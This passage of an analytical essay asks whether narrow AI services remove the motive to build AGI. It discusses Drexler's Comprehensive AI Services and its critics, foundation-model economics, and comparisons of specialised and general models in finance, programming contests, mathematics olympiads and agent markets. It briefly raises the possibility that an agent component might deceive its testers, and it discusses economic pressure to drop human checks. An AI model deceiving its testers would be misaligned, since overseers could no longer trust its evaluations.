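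Google was also an unusual investor. Its co-founder Larry Page, who was reportedly closely involved in the purchase, had said in 2000 that artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google. He and Sergey Brin held most of the votes, so other shareholders could not have stopped the spending on DeepMind.

The objection is right about the early years. Most ordinary investors refused to fund DeepMind in 2010 because the plan had no product and no date. Narrow AI was far weaker then than it is now, so satisfaction with it cannot explain their refusal. The objection is less convincing for the decisions of 2023 to 2026, when Google was responding to rivals and to paying customers. A company with no particular belief in AGI might have moved its staff the same way.

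Isomorphic gives better evidence about ordinary investors, because its later rounds included venture capital firms and state-backed funds. Those rounds were part of a wider trend. UA.News' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5 billion for AI drug development* cites a record $23.2 billion in funding for drug discovery start-ups in 2026. Narrow systems can attract large sums without a promise of AGI, but the money does not seem to have come at the expense of general AI. Thrive Capital and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, invested in both Isomorphic and OpenAI. Alphabet also did not have to choose between narrow and general AI, since outside investors now pay for much of its drug research while it continues to develop Gemini.

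## Comprehensive AI Services: the argument that narrow services leave no reason to build AGI

Google could pay for narrow and general AI at the same time, so DeepMind's history does not show whether anyone would still want AGI if narrow systems met every need. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that people who can get an AI service for any task, including creating new services, have little practical reason to build an AGI agent. He expects AI to develop as a collection of such services, a model he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

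Drexler used "AGI agent" to mean a single autonomous system that modifies itself, tends to pursue its own goals in the world, and whose workings are hidden from its users. He regarded the complete set of services as a form of general intelligence, and wrote that the "C" in CAIS amounts to the "G" in AGI. A finished CAIS would therefore count as AGI on the broad definition. So even if Drexler was right on every point, he showed only that people might not want AGI agents.

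### From services to a missing motive

Drexler began with two common reasons for thinking that AGI agents are unavoidable. The first is that any AI that improves AI will turn into such an agent. Drexler replied that researchers improve AI by designing, training and testing systems, and that software can gradually take over those jobs without any system modifying itself. The second is that AGI agents will be so valuable that nobody could resist building them, and his argument about incentives responds to this.

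Drexler's argument starts from the premise that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or disarming an opponent. They care about the quality and reliability of the service, how quickly they can get it and how much it costs. Drexler accepted that scientific curiosity and old ambitions would still draw some researchers to AGI agents. But he thought that military competition, economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare were stronger motives, and that none of them in itself required a self-directed agent.

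He added that no single service needs every competence. A system that drives a car doesn't need to be able to write a symphony. Some abilities, such as applying physical principles, are useful in many fields, while others matter in only a few. Customers collectively need a way to add competences whenever someone wants a new service.

Drexler thought that automated AI development would meet this need. Suppose a hospital wants a program that reads a new kind of scan. One service would use the doctors' requests to define a correct reading. Others would choose a design, train a model, test it on scans not used in training, and install it. A monitoring service would then collect its errors for the next version. Engineers already do all of this, and Drexler expected software to take over the steps gradually. Once that happened, people could order any service they lacked, and an AGI agent would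 offer them nothing more.

An AGI agent that could learn any job would have to do the same development work internally. Drexler complained that the standard picture of AGI hides this work inside the agent and so makes it look simple. He thought fitting everything into one agent would take a conceptual breakthrough, and he found the rewards for doing so "difficult to see". Separate components have familiar engineering advantages. Engineers can test a vision system by itself, reuse it in another product, and have independent systems criticise one another's designs. A component inside an agent is harder to test because the agent may have reasons to deceive the testers.

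The conclusion is nearly true by definition, because if the services are comprehensive, an AGI agent cannot offer anything they lack. Drexler wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise has either misunderstood CAIS or rejects it, for instance as infeasible. The dispute is therefore whether separate services could do everything as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a unified system. The premise that no service needs every competence doesn't settle this. A service that runs a company will never use every skill at once, but its designers cannot know which skills it will need next month.

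The argument also gives little support to the hope that better narrow AI will weaken the motive to build general AI. Drexler said that meeting the demand for new services would take "a general ability to expand the scope of available competencies". His conclusion depends on services that develop other services, and together these have to be very general. A better program for predicting protein structures adds one service to the collection, but the collection becomes comprehensive only if someone automates AI development.

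### Lower value, but also lower cost

Drexler thought people would probably build AGI agents "unless actively prevented", because so many want "to realize the dream of AGI". Services that could do anything could also build such an agent, which would lower the barriers to making one. He claimed only that access to services can "reduce the practical incentives" for developing potentially dangerous agents, which would add relatively little usefulness once the services existed.

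These statements are consistent, but they describe two effects that pull in opposite directions. Someone with purely practical aims will build an AGI agent if

*A* − *S* > *C*

where *A* is what the agent would be worth to its builder, *S* is what the available services are worth, and *C* is the extra cost of the agent. Better services raise *S*, which weakens the motive, but they also reduce *C*. Suppose that an agent would today be worth $100 billion more than the best services and would cost an extra $200 billion. Nobody with practical aims would build it. If better services later cut its advantage to $1 billion and its extra cost to $100 million, building it would become profitable even though it had become far less useful. The figures are only illustrations, but Drexler gave no reason to think that the advantage must fall faster than the cost.

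It would also take only one builder to create AGI. Some people want AGI for its own sake, and a company or state might want to have it before a rival does. Drexler put more hope in powerful services coming first, because people can then use them to design, monitor and constrain the agents that follow. He could be right even if the incentive to build agents stays strong.

### Agents, tools and slow people

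In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that AI systems that act for themselves will outcompete those that only advise. He mainly disputes Holden Karnofsky's idea that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to a person. Gwern lists Drexler's report among his links as the opposing view that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

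Part of Gwern's case rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps improve. If one step takes a share *h* of the total time, improving all the others can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions. The reward for removing the person therefore grows as the software gets better. Suppose a program takes nine hours to do a job and a human takes one hour to check it. Dropping the check saves only a tenth of the time. If a better program takes six minutes, dropping the check cuts the total from 66 minutes to six, making the job 11 times as fast.

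The same can happen with errors. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Gwern, from about 2007 players increasingly won because their human opponent made a mistake, sometimes just a misplaced click. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

Gwern also thinks that agents learn better than tools. A program that can request the most informative examples needs fewer than one that has to take whatever data it receives. A program that acts can also discover things missing from human records, as AlphaGo did when it moved from human games to playing against itself. He offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can refrain from acting, so it can match any tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. The proof assumes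 that the agent has enough data to learn to tell these situations apart. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train.

Gwern's argument is strong against any plan in which a person approves every step, but weaker against Drexler, whose services include agents with bounded tasks, such as autopilots. Drexler could also accept that systems learn better when something chooses their data, because a separate development service could choose it. For example, the program that selects training images for a scan reader need not read scans itself. Gwern's argument explains why customers want software that acts, but it doesn't show that they want one agent that can do many different tasks.

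People might still have a reason to build AGI if checking the work as it passes between services causes delays. *How Lumpy AI Services?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes an example from Peter McCluskey. To cure cancer with Drexler's services, people would break the problem into narrower goals and check that each was compatible with human welfare. McCluskey guessed that this might take hours to months longer than giving the whole problem to an AGI agent. He had not thought of a realistic case in which the delay would give people a strong incentive to use an agent, but he found the cancer example close enough "to be unsettling".

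### Whether the work divides

Richard Ngo discussed Drexler's forecast with him several times and, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), agreed with much of it. He was broadly sympathetic to the claim that AI services will be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone develops a single superhuman AGI. For instance, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding law as they do.

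But Ngo saw a dilemma in the model. The more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make safe, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. The safety problem matters a great deal to society, but the competition problem is the one that would give a buyer a reason to want the agent.

Ngo expects services to combine badly mainly because many complex tasks don't separate into parts. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went along, and draw on wide background knowledge. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. People also use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, putting them in one system would probably be more efficient, especially if that system could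 then learn new tasks quickly without retraining. Ngo thinks such a system would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense.

Something must also decide which services to use for an unfamiliar job and in what order. Ngo thought this overseer would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans, so it would closely resemble the agent that CAIS was supposed to make unnecessary. He guessed Drexler would answer that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. In that case, their disagreement would be about how well such an overseer could compete with an undivided one.

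Drexler's best reply on shared faculties is that a system can have knowledge far beyond what its job covers. A translation program works better with some knowledge of medicine, law and history, but it still only translates. This partly answers Ngo's concern about safety. It is a weaker answer to the economic objection, because if hundreds of services benefit from the same broad knowledge, a company can save money by having one system acquire it for all of them.

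Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to this argument. He expected services to arrive first, because structured systems need less computing power, but he thought a single AGI agent would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. His evidence came from recent machine learning. Engineers used to divide a problem such as recognising objects in a picture into stages and design each stage by hand. They then found that a single network did better if they trained it "end to end", from the raw picture to the final answer, so that it learned the stages in training. Shah said this had happened in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be happening in robotics.

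Drexler answered this in his report. End-to-end training is powerful within a task, but general ability covers many tasks, each with its own route from input to output. There is no obvious reason why a network that learns to turn speech into text should also learn to plan traffic. Shah's examples showed that one network could replace the stages of a single job, but not that one network should do every job. Drexler's answer was reasonable in 2019, but it is much weaker now because predicting text turned out to be one training task that exercises many abilities at once.

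Hanson defended Drexler with an argument about "lumpiness". A group of tasks forms a lump if splitting it among separate services would be much less efficient than keeping it together. Hanson thought the critics were assuming very large lumps without evidence. Economists have studied a similar question about whether firms should make what they need or buy it from others. Making something in-house tends to be worthwhile if it needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions, or if a useful contract with an outsider is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms are usually more efficient. Marx and Engels expected a few giant firms to absorb everything, but Hanson noted that most scholars now reject that prediction. He also warned that beginners often overestimate how easy it is to build large software with little internal structure.

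The comparison with firms makes a single all-purpose system look less inevitable, but it gives little evidence about how general the workers need to be. The employees of a small accounting firm do narrow work, but each has the full range of human intelligence, and most could have learned a different job. An economy can therefore divide its labour very finely and still depend on workers with general intelligence. AI has since developed in much the same way, with general systems doing narrow work.

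### One general model, many services

Drexler's report appeared early in 2019, a few weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-2. AI companies now train one large general-purpose model, often called a foundation model, on a broad range of data and then adapt it to particular tasks. This proved to be the most important development for Drexler's account, and the report left it out. A reader of the report could easily have pictured developers training a separate model for each service, beginning with the tasks that were cheapest to automate.

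A little arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Suppose that training a good enough model from scratch costs *F* for each task, that a general-purpose model costs *G*, and that adapting it costs *a* for each task. For *n* tasks, separate models cost *nF* and the shared approach costs *G* + *na*, so sharing is cheaper when

*n* > *G* / (*F* − *a*).

If *F* is $20 million, *a* is $1 million and *G* is $950 million, the two approaches cost the same at 50 tasks. At 1,000 tasks, the separate models would cost $20 billion and the shared approach just under $2 billion. The prices are made up, but any company that has to cover enough tasks will face a similar calculation if adaptation is cheap and reasonably effective.

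Under these conditions, demand for narrow services becomes a reason to pay for generality. A company might want to sell only programs for translation, customer support and bookkeeping, and still do best by building or renting a general-purpose model. The fixed-cost argument for general AI then applies even to a company that has no interest in AGI. This also weakens Hanson's case for small lumps, because even if the services are small and separate, the model behind them is one very large lump that few companies can afford to train.

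Specialisation is still useful because a smaller model costs less per use. A company that translates millions of documents a day may save a good deal of money by adapting or compressing a model for that one purpose, though it would need to measure how much performance it lost or gained.

A general-purpose model is not the AGI agent that Drexler had in mind. Its developers train it and then run copies that do not normally rewrite themselves. Drexler insisted that learning a skill and exercising it are separate processes, and that people wrongly combine them when they imagine a superintelligent agent. Foundation models fit that distinction well. But he was wrong, or at least incomplete, about where generality would be useful, because broad knowledge turned out to be cheaper to acquire in a single model, even for companies that meant to use it in many separate products.

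### The forecast in 2025 and 2026

The market for AI agents shows the same mixture. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that nearly all of them relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Only the agents from frontier laboratories and Chinese developers ran on their makers' own models. Most of the rest consisted of "scaffolding", software that gives somebody else's model its instructions, tools and order of work. The products closely resemble Drexler's world of services, though the models they run on bear little resemblance to it.

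Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind revive his economic argument in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), adapting it to this market. They argue that the most advanced models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialised one might still cost slightly less. They expect progress to come largely from software that sends each task to a suitable agent. For example, an agent producing a financial report might ask a second to find company filings and market news, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, and then write the summary itself.

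The argument is plausible, but it does not show that each service needs a narrow model. Tomašev and colleagues note that cooperating agents may be copies of the same base model, in which case they could differ only in their instructions and the tools they can use. Each agent would be narrow in its role, as an accountant is. The claim about cost also needs comparisons of price and quality on particular tasks, since a more expensive model may need fewer attempts or less checking.

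Gwern's prediction about autonomy has held up well. The AI Agent Index grades agents by how much they do without human intervention, and the highest level it reports is 5. Browser agents were at levels 4 and 5. Business agents were at levels 1 and 2 in design but reached levels 3 to 5 when companies deployed them. heise online's *AI agents*, a news report on the index, adds that 80 percent of the agents came out or gained significant new abilities to act in 2024 and 2025. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?* attributes the trend to users wanting agents and companies wanting to sell them.

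The number of agents on sale is a poor guide to how much work they do. AI Accelerator Institute's *The age of AI evangelism is over*, a second-hand account of Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports that agent deployment is in single digits in nearly every business function. Such figures go out of date quickly, and the account gives few details about how they were measured, but they suggest that companies were much slower to start using agents regularly than developers were to release them.

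Drexler can reasonably count most of these products as agent services, since a customer gives the agent a job and it is supposed to stop when the job is done. But the category becomes less informative as the jobs get longer and more varied. An agent that can operate any website for a customer already works autonomously across a wide range of tasks, even if each request is bounded. Drexler warned that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and a developer could move from one to the other through ordinary product improvements without ever deciding to build an AGI agent.

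Drexler's forecast about incentives has held up less well than his description of the products. He wrote that the practical incentives for developing AGI agents "appear surprisingly weak". Customers do mostly pay for help with tasks, and there is little sign that they want software that modifies itself and chooses its own goals. But because so many services run on the same few models, a model that handles more kinds of work, or works longer without help, can improve hundreds of products at once. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to make models both broader and more autonomous, which Drexler's argument gave readers no reason to expect. Their motive might have been even stronger without all these services, but there is no way to observe that.

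Some later writers have turned Drexler's model into a route to AGI. *Position* (2026) presents systems of coordinated agents as a foreseeable path to it. The paper notes that nobody had yet proved such systems better overall than a single large model, and offers its own derivations to show that they generalise far better and learn from far fewer examples. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reverses Drexler's order of events. It cites him for the idea that collective systems may emerge from a market in AI services, but its collectives are made up of systems that are already AGIs, and they give rise to superintelligence.

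Tomašev and colleagues depart furthest from the idea that AGI needs its own motive. They suggest that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them an AGI, that can find one another and trade skills. Each customer would have wanted only a cheaper way to do a particular task. The network could become general as standard ways of connecting agents made them easier to combine, and people might not notice immediately. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, companies could produce AGI just by meeting the demand for narrow services.

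## Specialised models against general-purpose ones in finance, programming and mathematics

A company that sells only narrow products may run them on a general-purpose model because one shared model costs less than many separate ones, or because the general-purpose model is better at the work. If a model trained on all kinds of text judges financial news more accurately than one trained for finance, a bank that only wants its news judged will still pay for the broader model, and its money will go to the developers of general AI.

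Finance, programming and mathematics allow fairly direct comparisons, because in each field a capable team built a specialised system and a general-purpose model soon did the same kind of work. The general-purpose models mostly won, but some of the winners had extra training in the field, and some of the specialised systems they beat contained general-purpose models. The results are therefore less clear-cut than they look from the scores alone.

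### Why broad training can help with a narrow job

Most of what a model needs to understand a sentence about bonds is general knowledge of language and numbers, such as that "failed to fall" means the price held up, or that 4.5 is more than 4.25. It can learn this from novels and court judgments as well as from market reports, a benefit that researchers call transfer. Suppose, for illustration, that a page of general text teaches a model one-twentieth as much about financial language as a page of financial text does. Ten billion general pages would then teach it as much as 500 million financial ones, and a financial company might struggle to collect that many.

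General-purpose models also benefit from scale. A developer that sells one model to a hundred industries can spend far more on it than a developer that sells to only one, so a specialised model usually competes against a much larger one. Larger models trained with more computing power have tended to perform better.

The best-known argument for scale is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, and that this helps at first but is eventually overtaken by methods that can use ever more computing power. He named search and learning as the two methods that scale in this way, and took examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

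Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is about general methods, though people often cite it in favour of general-purpose models. A general method can produce a very narrow system. AlphaZero follows Sutton's advice almost perfectly, yet its chess network cannot play Go. The essay's argument favours general-purpose models only where the method that scales best also works best on data from many fields at once. That turned out to be true of predicting text but less true of predicting protein structures, where AlphaFold 2 succeeded with a good deal of built-in knowledge.

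A general-purpose model should also lose under some conditions. Transfer depends on the fields having something in common, and the "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method can be better than the others across every possible problem. If the useful data are private or scarce, such as a manufacturer's records of rare turbine faults, the general-purpose model was probably not trained on anything like them. But scarcity also hurts the specialised model, and the manufacturer might do best to adapt a general-purpose model with the few records it has. The case is clearer for unusual types of data, because a model trained on text and pictures has no ready way to take in millions of air-pressure readings. A general-purpose model may also be too slow for some tasks. A bank has a fraction of a second to approve a card payment, and it cannot use a slightly more accurate answer that arrives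 late.

### BloombergGPT

Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, had unusually good reasons to train its own language model. It had collected financial documents for decades, and small models trained only on scientific or medical text had recently beaten general-purpose ones in those fields. In March 2023, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues described in *BloombergGPT* what they believed was the first large language model specialised for finance. It had 50.6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

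Wu and colleagues assembled about 709 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) for Bloomberg's specialised model. Financial documents supplied 51 percent of them, and general text, including Wikipedia, books and computer code, supplied the other 49 percent. The team chose this mixture because Bloomberg needed the model for a wide variety of tasks, most but not all of them financial.

The financial half of the training set was also less distinctive than it sounds. Web pages made up 82 percent of that half, and Bloomberg's own journalism and analysis made up only 0.7 percent of the whole set. Bloomberg selected the pages for their financial content, but a developer that copied a large part of the web would probably have picked up many of them anyway. Company filings were a better source of exclusive knowledge. Most are long PDFs that general training sets left out, and BloombergGPT had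 its largest lead over other models in predicting the text of new filings.

Training BloombergGPT took about 53 days on 512 of Nvidia's A100 chips. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper on a freely available alternative, puts this at 650,000 chip-hours and $2.67 million. Wu and colleagues had a budget of 1.3 million chip-hours, for which the usual rules for balancing a model's size against its data called for more than 1.1 trillion tokens. Even with Bloomberg's archives, they did not have enough financial text to reach that figure without adding so much general text that financial documents made up less than half of the total, which they did not want.

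BloombergGPT clearly beat three general-purpose models on financial tasks, including one with more than three times as many parameters. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that BloombergGPT came out. A few months later, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT and with much smaller models, each trained for one task. All the scores below run from 0 to 100. The last row gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, and the other rows give an F1 score, which falls when a model gives wrong answers or misses right ones.

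| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging the tone towards one company or topic | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Identifying how names in company filings are related | no score | 47 | 56 |
| Answering linked questions about financial figures | 43 | 76 | 61 |

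GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks they shared. Its lead was large on the linked questions, which depend heavily on arithmetic and on following a conversation. Neither skill is particularly financial, so the result fits the idea of transfer. BloombergGPT beat GPT-4 at finding names, but financial training is unlikely to explain that win, because GPT-NeoX, a general-purpose model less than half BloombergGPT's size, matched its score of 61.

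The comparison has weaknesses. Bloomberg kept its model private, so Li and colleagues had to copy its scores from Bloomberg's paper and could not be sure they had used the same test sentences throughout. GPT-4 may have seen some of the public test data in training, and they could not test it on the 12 internal tasks that Bloomberg considered closest to its actual needs. They suggested that GPT-4 may have won because it was larger, in which case the result is weak evidence about the effect of breadth. That would matter little to a bank choosing between the two, because the wide market for a general-purpose model funds its larger size.

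The small models did better against GPT-4 than BloombergGPT did, beating GPT-4 on three tasks and coming within two points of it on two others. Most were adapted general-purpose models from the BERT family, though much smaller than GPT-4. The exception was the name-finder, which used an older statistical method. It was brittle, like the expert systems of the 1980s, scoring 83 after training on similar financial agreements but only 17 after training on general text.

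BloombergGPT reasoned less well than GPT-4, and a far cheaper model was often more accurate on well-defined tasks. Keeping it current was also a problem, because financial knowledge goes out of date quickly and retraining is expensive, as *FinGPT* points out. Developers of general-purpose models have to retrain too, but they can spread the cost over customers across industries.

### Programming contests

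OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a model that engineers had specialised for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) with a later one that had no contest strategy. In the IOI, school students write programs to solve six difficult problems. OpenAI entered the specialised model, o1-ioi, in 2024 under the same conditions as the students, with ten hours for the contest and up to 50 submissions for each problem.

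The engineers started from o1, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They trained it further on hard programming problems to produce o1-ioi, then designed a contest strategy by hand. The IOI scores each problem's subtasks separately, so the engineers had o1-ioi write 10,000 programs for each subtask. The model also wrote test inputs, and the engineers' software ran every program on them and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. The software ranked the groups, partly with a scoring function trained to recognise good solutions, and submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups, beginning with the hardest subtasks.

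With this strategy, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the human contestants. Submitting 50 randomly chosen programs for each problem would have scored 156 on average, so the strategy added 57 points. When OpenAI later raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 362.14 without any selection strategy, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It had already written programs good enough for gold, but the strategy did not select enough of them for the 50 submissions allowed per problem.

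OpenAI then gave the same problems to o3, o1's successor, without the subtasks or the grouping. The researchers generated 1,024 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation. It scored 395.64, comfortably enough for gold within the normal submission limit. During training, o3 had developed its own way of checking its work, which was to write a slow, simple program that was almost certainly correct and compare that program's outputs with those of the fast program written for submission.

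Ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, complicate this apparent example of the bitter lesson. In OpenAI's simulated contests, o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra programming training raised it to 1807, and adding the full hand-made strategy raised it to 2214. The later o3 reached 2724 without that strategy. Specialisation therefore raised the same underlying model's rating by 541 points, and the general-purpose successor scored another 510 points higher.

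It is also debatable how general o3's advantage was. OpenAI attributes the improvement to more reinforcement learning, and programming problems are ideal for that because a computer can mark the answers. The paper doesn't give the share of o3's training spent on programming. The model that took the IOI test also had more recent training data, and OpenAI tested it after the event, whereas o1-ioi had competed live. The results are good evidence that o3 did not need the hand-made strategy, but much weaker evidence that it could do without a lot of practice at programming.

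Buyers may care more about when a general-purpose model will overtake a specialised system than about why. A specialised system can be worth building if it earns back its cost before then. If buyers expect it to be overtaken within a year, they have less reason to invest in it and more reason to wait for the general-purpose model. General-purpose models would then win some customers before they perform better than specialised systems.

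o3's gains also extended beyond the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software faults, o3 beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points without a specialised strategy. The size of that gain is doubtful, because OpenAI has since stopped trusting the benchmark, partly because models had been trained on some of its problems. But o1-ioi's strategy could hardly have helped there, since it depended on the IOI's subtasks and the many submissions the contest allows.

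Hand-made strategies are still in use. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, by Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at Nvidia (2025), describes one that reached gold level on the 2025 IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. The method closely resembles the one OpenAI had found unnecessary for o3. It generates a very large number of programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and takes turns submitting from them. Such engineering can make up for a weaker model if the user has enough computing power to generate so many attempts. But the model itself is general-purpose, and only the software around it is specific to the contest.

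### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth seven points each, which students work on in two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, attempted the 2024 problems.

AlphaProof worked in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. DeepMind adapted Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Another network searched through possible proof steps, much as AlphaZero searches through possible moves. DeepMind trained this network on each proof that Lean accepted, which helped it find harder ones. Lean provided the exact rules and definite results that AlphaZero had needed in board games. During the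 contest, AlphaProof kept training on variations of a problem until it could solve the original.

For the contest, people translated the problems into formal language by hand. The two systems solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for others. Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, chair of the committee that selected the problems, gave the solutions 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five students had solved, but neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

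By the next summer, DeepMind no longer needed the translation. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported that a version of Gemini scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit, and IMO coordinators graded the work. Dawn (2025) reported that OpenAI also claimed 35 points for an experimental reasoning model, but VentureBeat described a backlash against the company for bypassing the official process.

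DeepMind gave the Gemini model extra reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, access to a collection of high-quality solutions, and general hints about IMO problems. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions before the problems can enter their training data, found that models already available to customers scored below 40 percent on the 2025 IMO, compared with 83 percent for DeepMind's version. A writer at Epoch AI, a research organisation, was not very surprised by the gold medal, because earlier models had seemed to need only minor improvements to solve many such problems. If that is right, the extra training mostly helped the general-purpose model do what it could nearly do already.

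Comparing the two years is imperfect because both involved a mix of specialised and general-purpose methods. In 2024 Gemini had supplied the training problems for AlphaProof and the basis for AlphaGeometry 2's language model, and in 2025 the general-purpose model had specialised training. The problems also differed between the years. Still, DeepMind had both kinds of system and every reason to use whichever worked best, and it moved most of the work into Gemini. This saved a great deal of time and removed the need for an expert to translate the problems, which would matter to a mathematician working on her own problem.

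In 2026, IMO scores stopped distinguishing the systems. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each reported full marks, which only seven of the 666 students achieved. The companies received the problems after the students had finished, had to submit answers within a time limit, and could not intervene while their systems worked. The organisers graded both companies' answers.

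Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, ran his own test and reported full marks for four more systems. Three came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, which all develop general-purpose models, and the fourth came from Axiom Math, a start-up that specialises in mathematics. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that many news reports treated these results as equal to the official ones, although agents based on Anthropic's Claude had done the marking. Even if the marks were right, a tie at the maximum cannot show whether Axiom's specialisation helps, though a test with harder mathematics might.

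Formal language still has a role in mathematics because it makes proofs easier to trust. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the published AlphaProof research, notes that the reasoning of models that work in ordinary language is difficult to verify. A committee can mark a dozen Olympiad proofs, but it can't feasibly check hundreds of new research papers. When OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results on a range of open problems in October 2026, the company also released formal Lean versions of proofs. Lean is very narrow software, and it complements a theorem-proving model fairly directly by making the model more valuable to mathematicians who would otherwise have to check every line themselves.

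### Weather forecasts and small language models

Specialised AI has done well in weather forecasting, without much competition from general-purpose models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI forecasting system alongside its physics-based model in February 2025. The system learned from decades of weather records how the state of the atmosphere at one moment leads to its state a few hours later, and it repeats this step to forecast the days ahead. According to the centre, it is more accurate than the physics-based model on many measures and uses far less energy.

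A language model can add little to weather forecasting because most of what it has learned from text doesn't describe precisely how air moves. A general-purpose model could call on the forecasting system and explain its output to a farmer, but the forecast would still come from the specialised system. Weather forecasting also has plenty of good data and a clear test of success, the advantages that DeepMind found in protein folding. But like AlphaFold, the forecasting system mainly took over work from an older scientific method, so its success removes little existing demand for general AI.

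Small language models pose a more direct challenge, because they compete for requests that general-purpose models now handle. An AI agent that books a trip may call its language model dozens of times, often for tasks as simple as extracting a date from an email. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues against sending all such requests to one large general-purpose model and sets out a procedure for moving them to small ones. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends using small models by default and large ones only for the hardest cases, such as multi-step reasoning or judgments that affect safety. The survey also argues that an agent's speed and reliability often depend more on how it coordinates its tools than on how much knowledge its model contains.

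Suppose an agent makes 100 requests to finish a job, and a large model costs two cents per request. The job costs $2. If a small model can handle 90 of the requests at a tenth of a cent each, the total falls to 29 cents, of which 20 cents goes to the large model's developer. That developer has lost 90 percent of its revenue from the job and would need customers to run ten times as many jobs to make up for it. The prices are invented, but they show how a small model could substitute for a large one without customers noticing any loss of quality.

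The argument has limits as a case for narrow AI. Both papers advocate a way of building agents, but neither shows that businesses have widely adopted it. Many small models are also not specialised but general-purpose models with fewer parameters. Developers often train them on the output of larger models, so a better large model can lead to better small ones. The large model also still handles the difficult requests, and a customer who has saved $1.71 on the easy ones may be willing to pay more for a model that gets the last ten right.

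### A market of specialised agents

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a generalist would take over when specialists had to compete with it. They built an artificial market in which AI agents bid for the right to work on a task. Each agent consisted of instructions for a language model, a fixed bid and a sum of imaginary money. Separate parts of the instructions determined when the agent should offer to act and what it should do.

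At each step, the highest bidder among the willing agents acted and paid its bid to the previous agent. Any reward for solving the task went to the agent acting at that point. An agent could therefore profit without finishing a task, by leaving the work in a state that others would pay to take over. Agents also paid rent, so idle ones gradually lost money. The program replaced bankrupt agents with revised versions and copied the richest with small changes to their instructions.

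In one test, Qi and colleagues used questions about company filings that required four different tools. Each specialist agent could use only one tool, and they added a generalist that could use all four. The generalist multiplied briefly after about 11 tasks but soon fell back to one agent, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. They explain that the specialists developed precise rules for their own tools, whereas the generalist accumulated broad instructions that diluted one another.

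On average, the market as a whole outperformed a single agent in finance but not in mathematics. In its best run, its score on the finance questions rose from 45 to 60 percent over 30 training tasks. Its average was 52.5 percent, compared with 45 for a single agent with all the tools. In mathematics, agents that could write only short answers improved from 16 to 57 percent in the best run, but the average was 44. The same model working alone without that restriction scored 52 percent.

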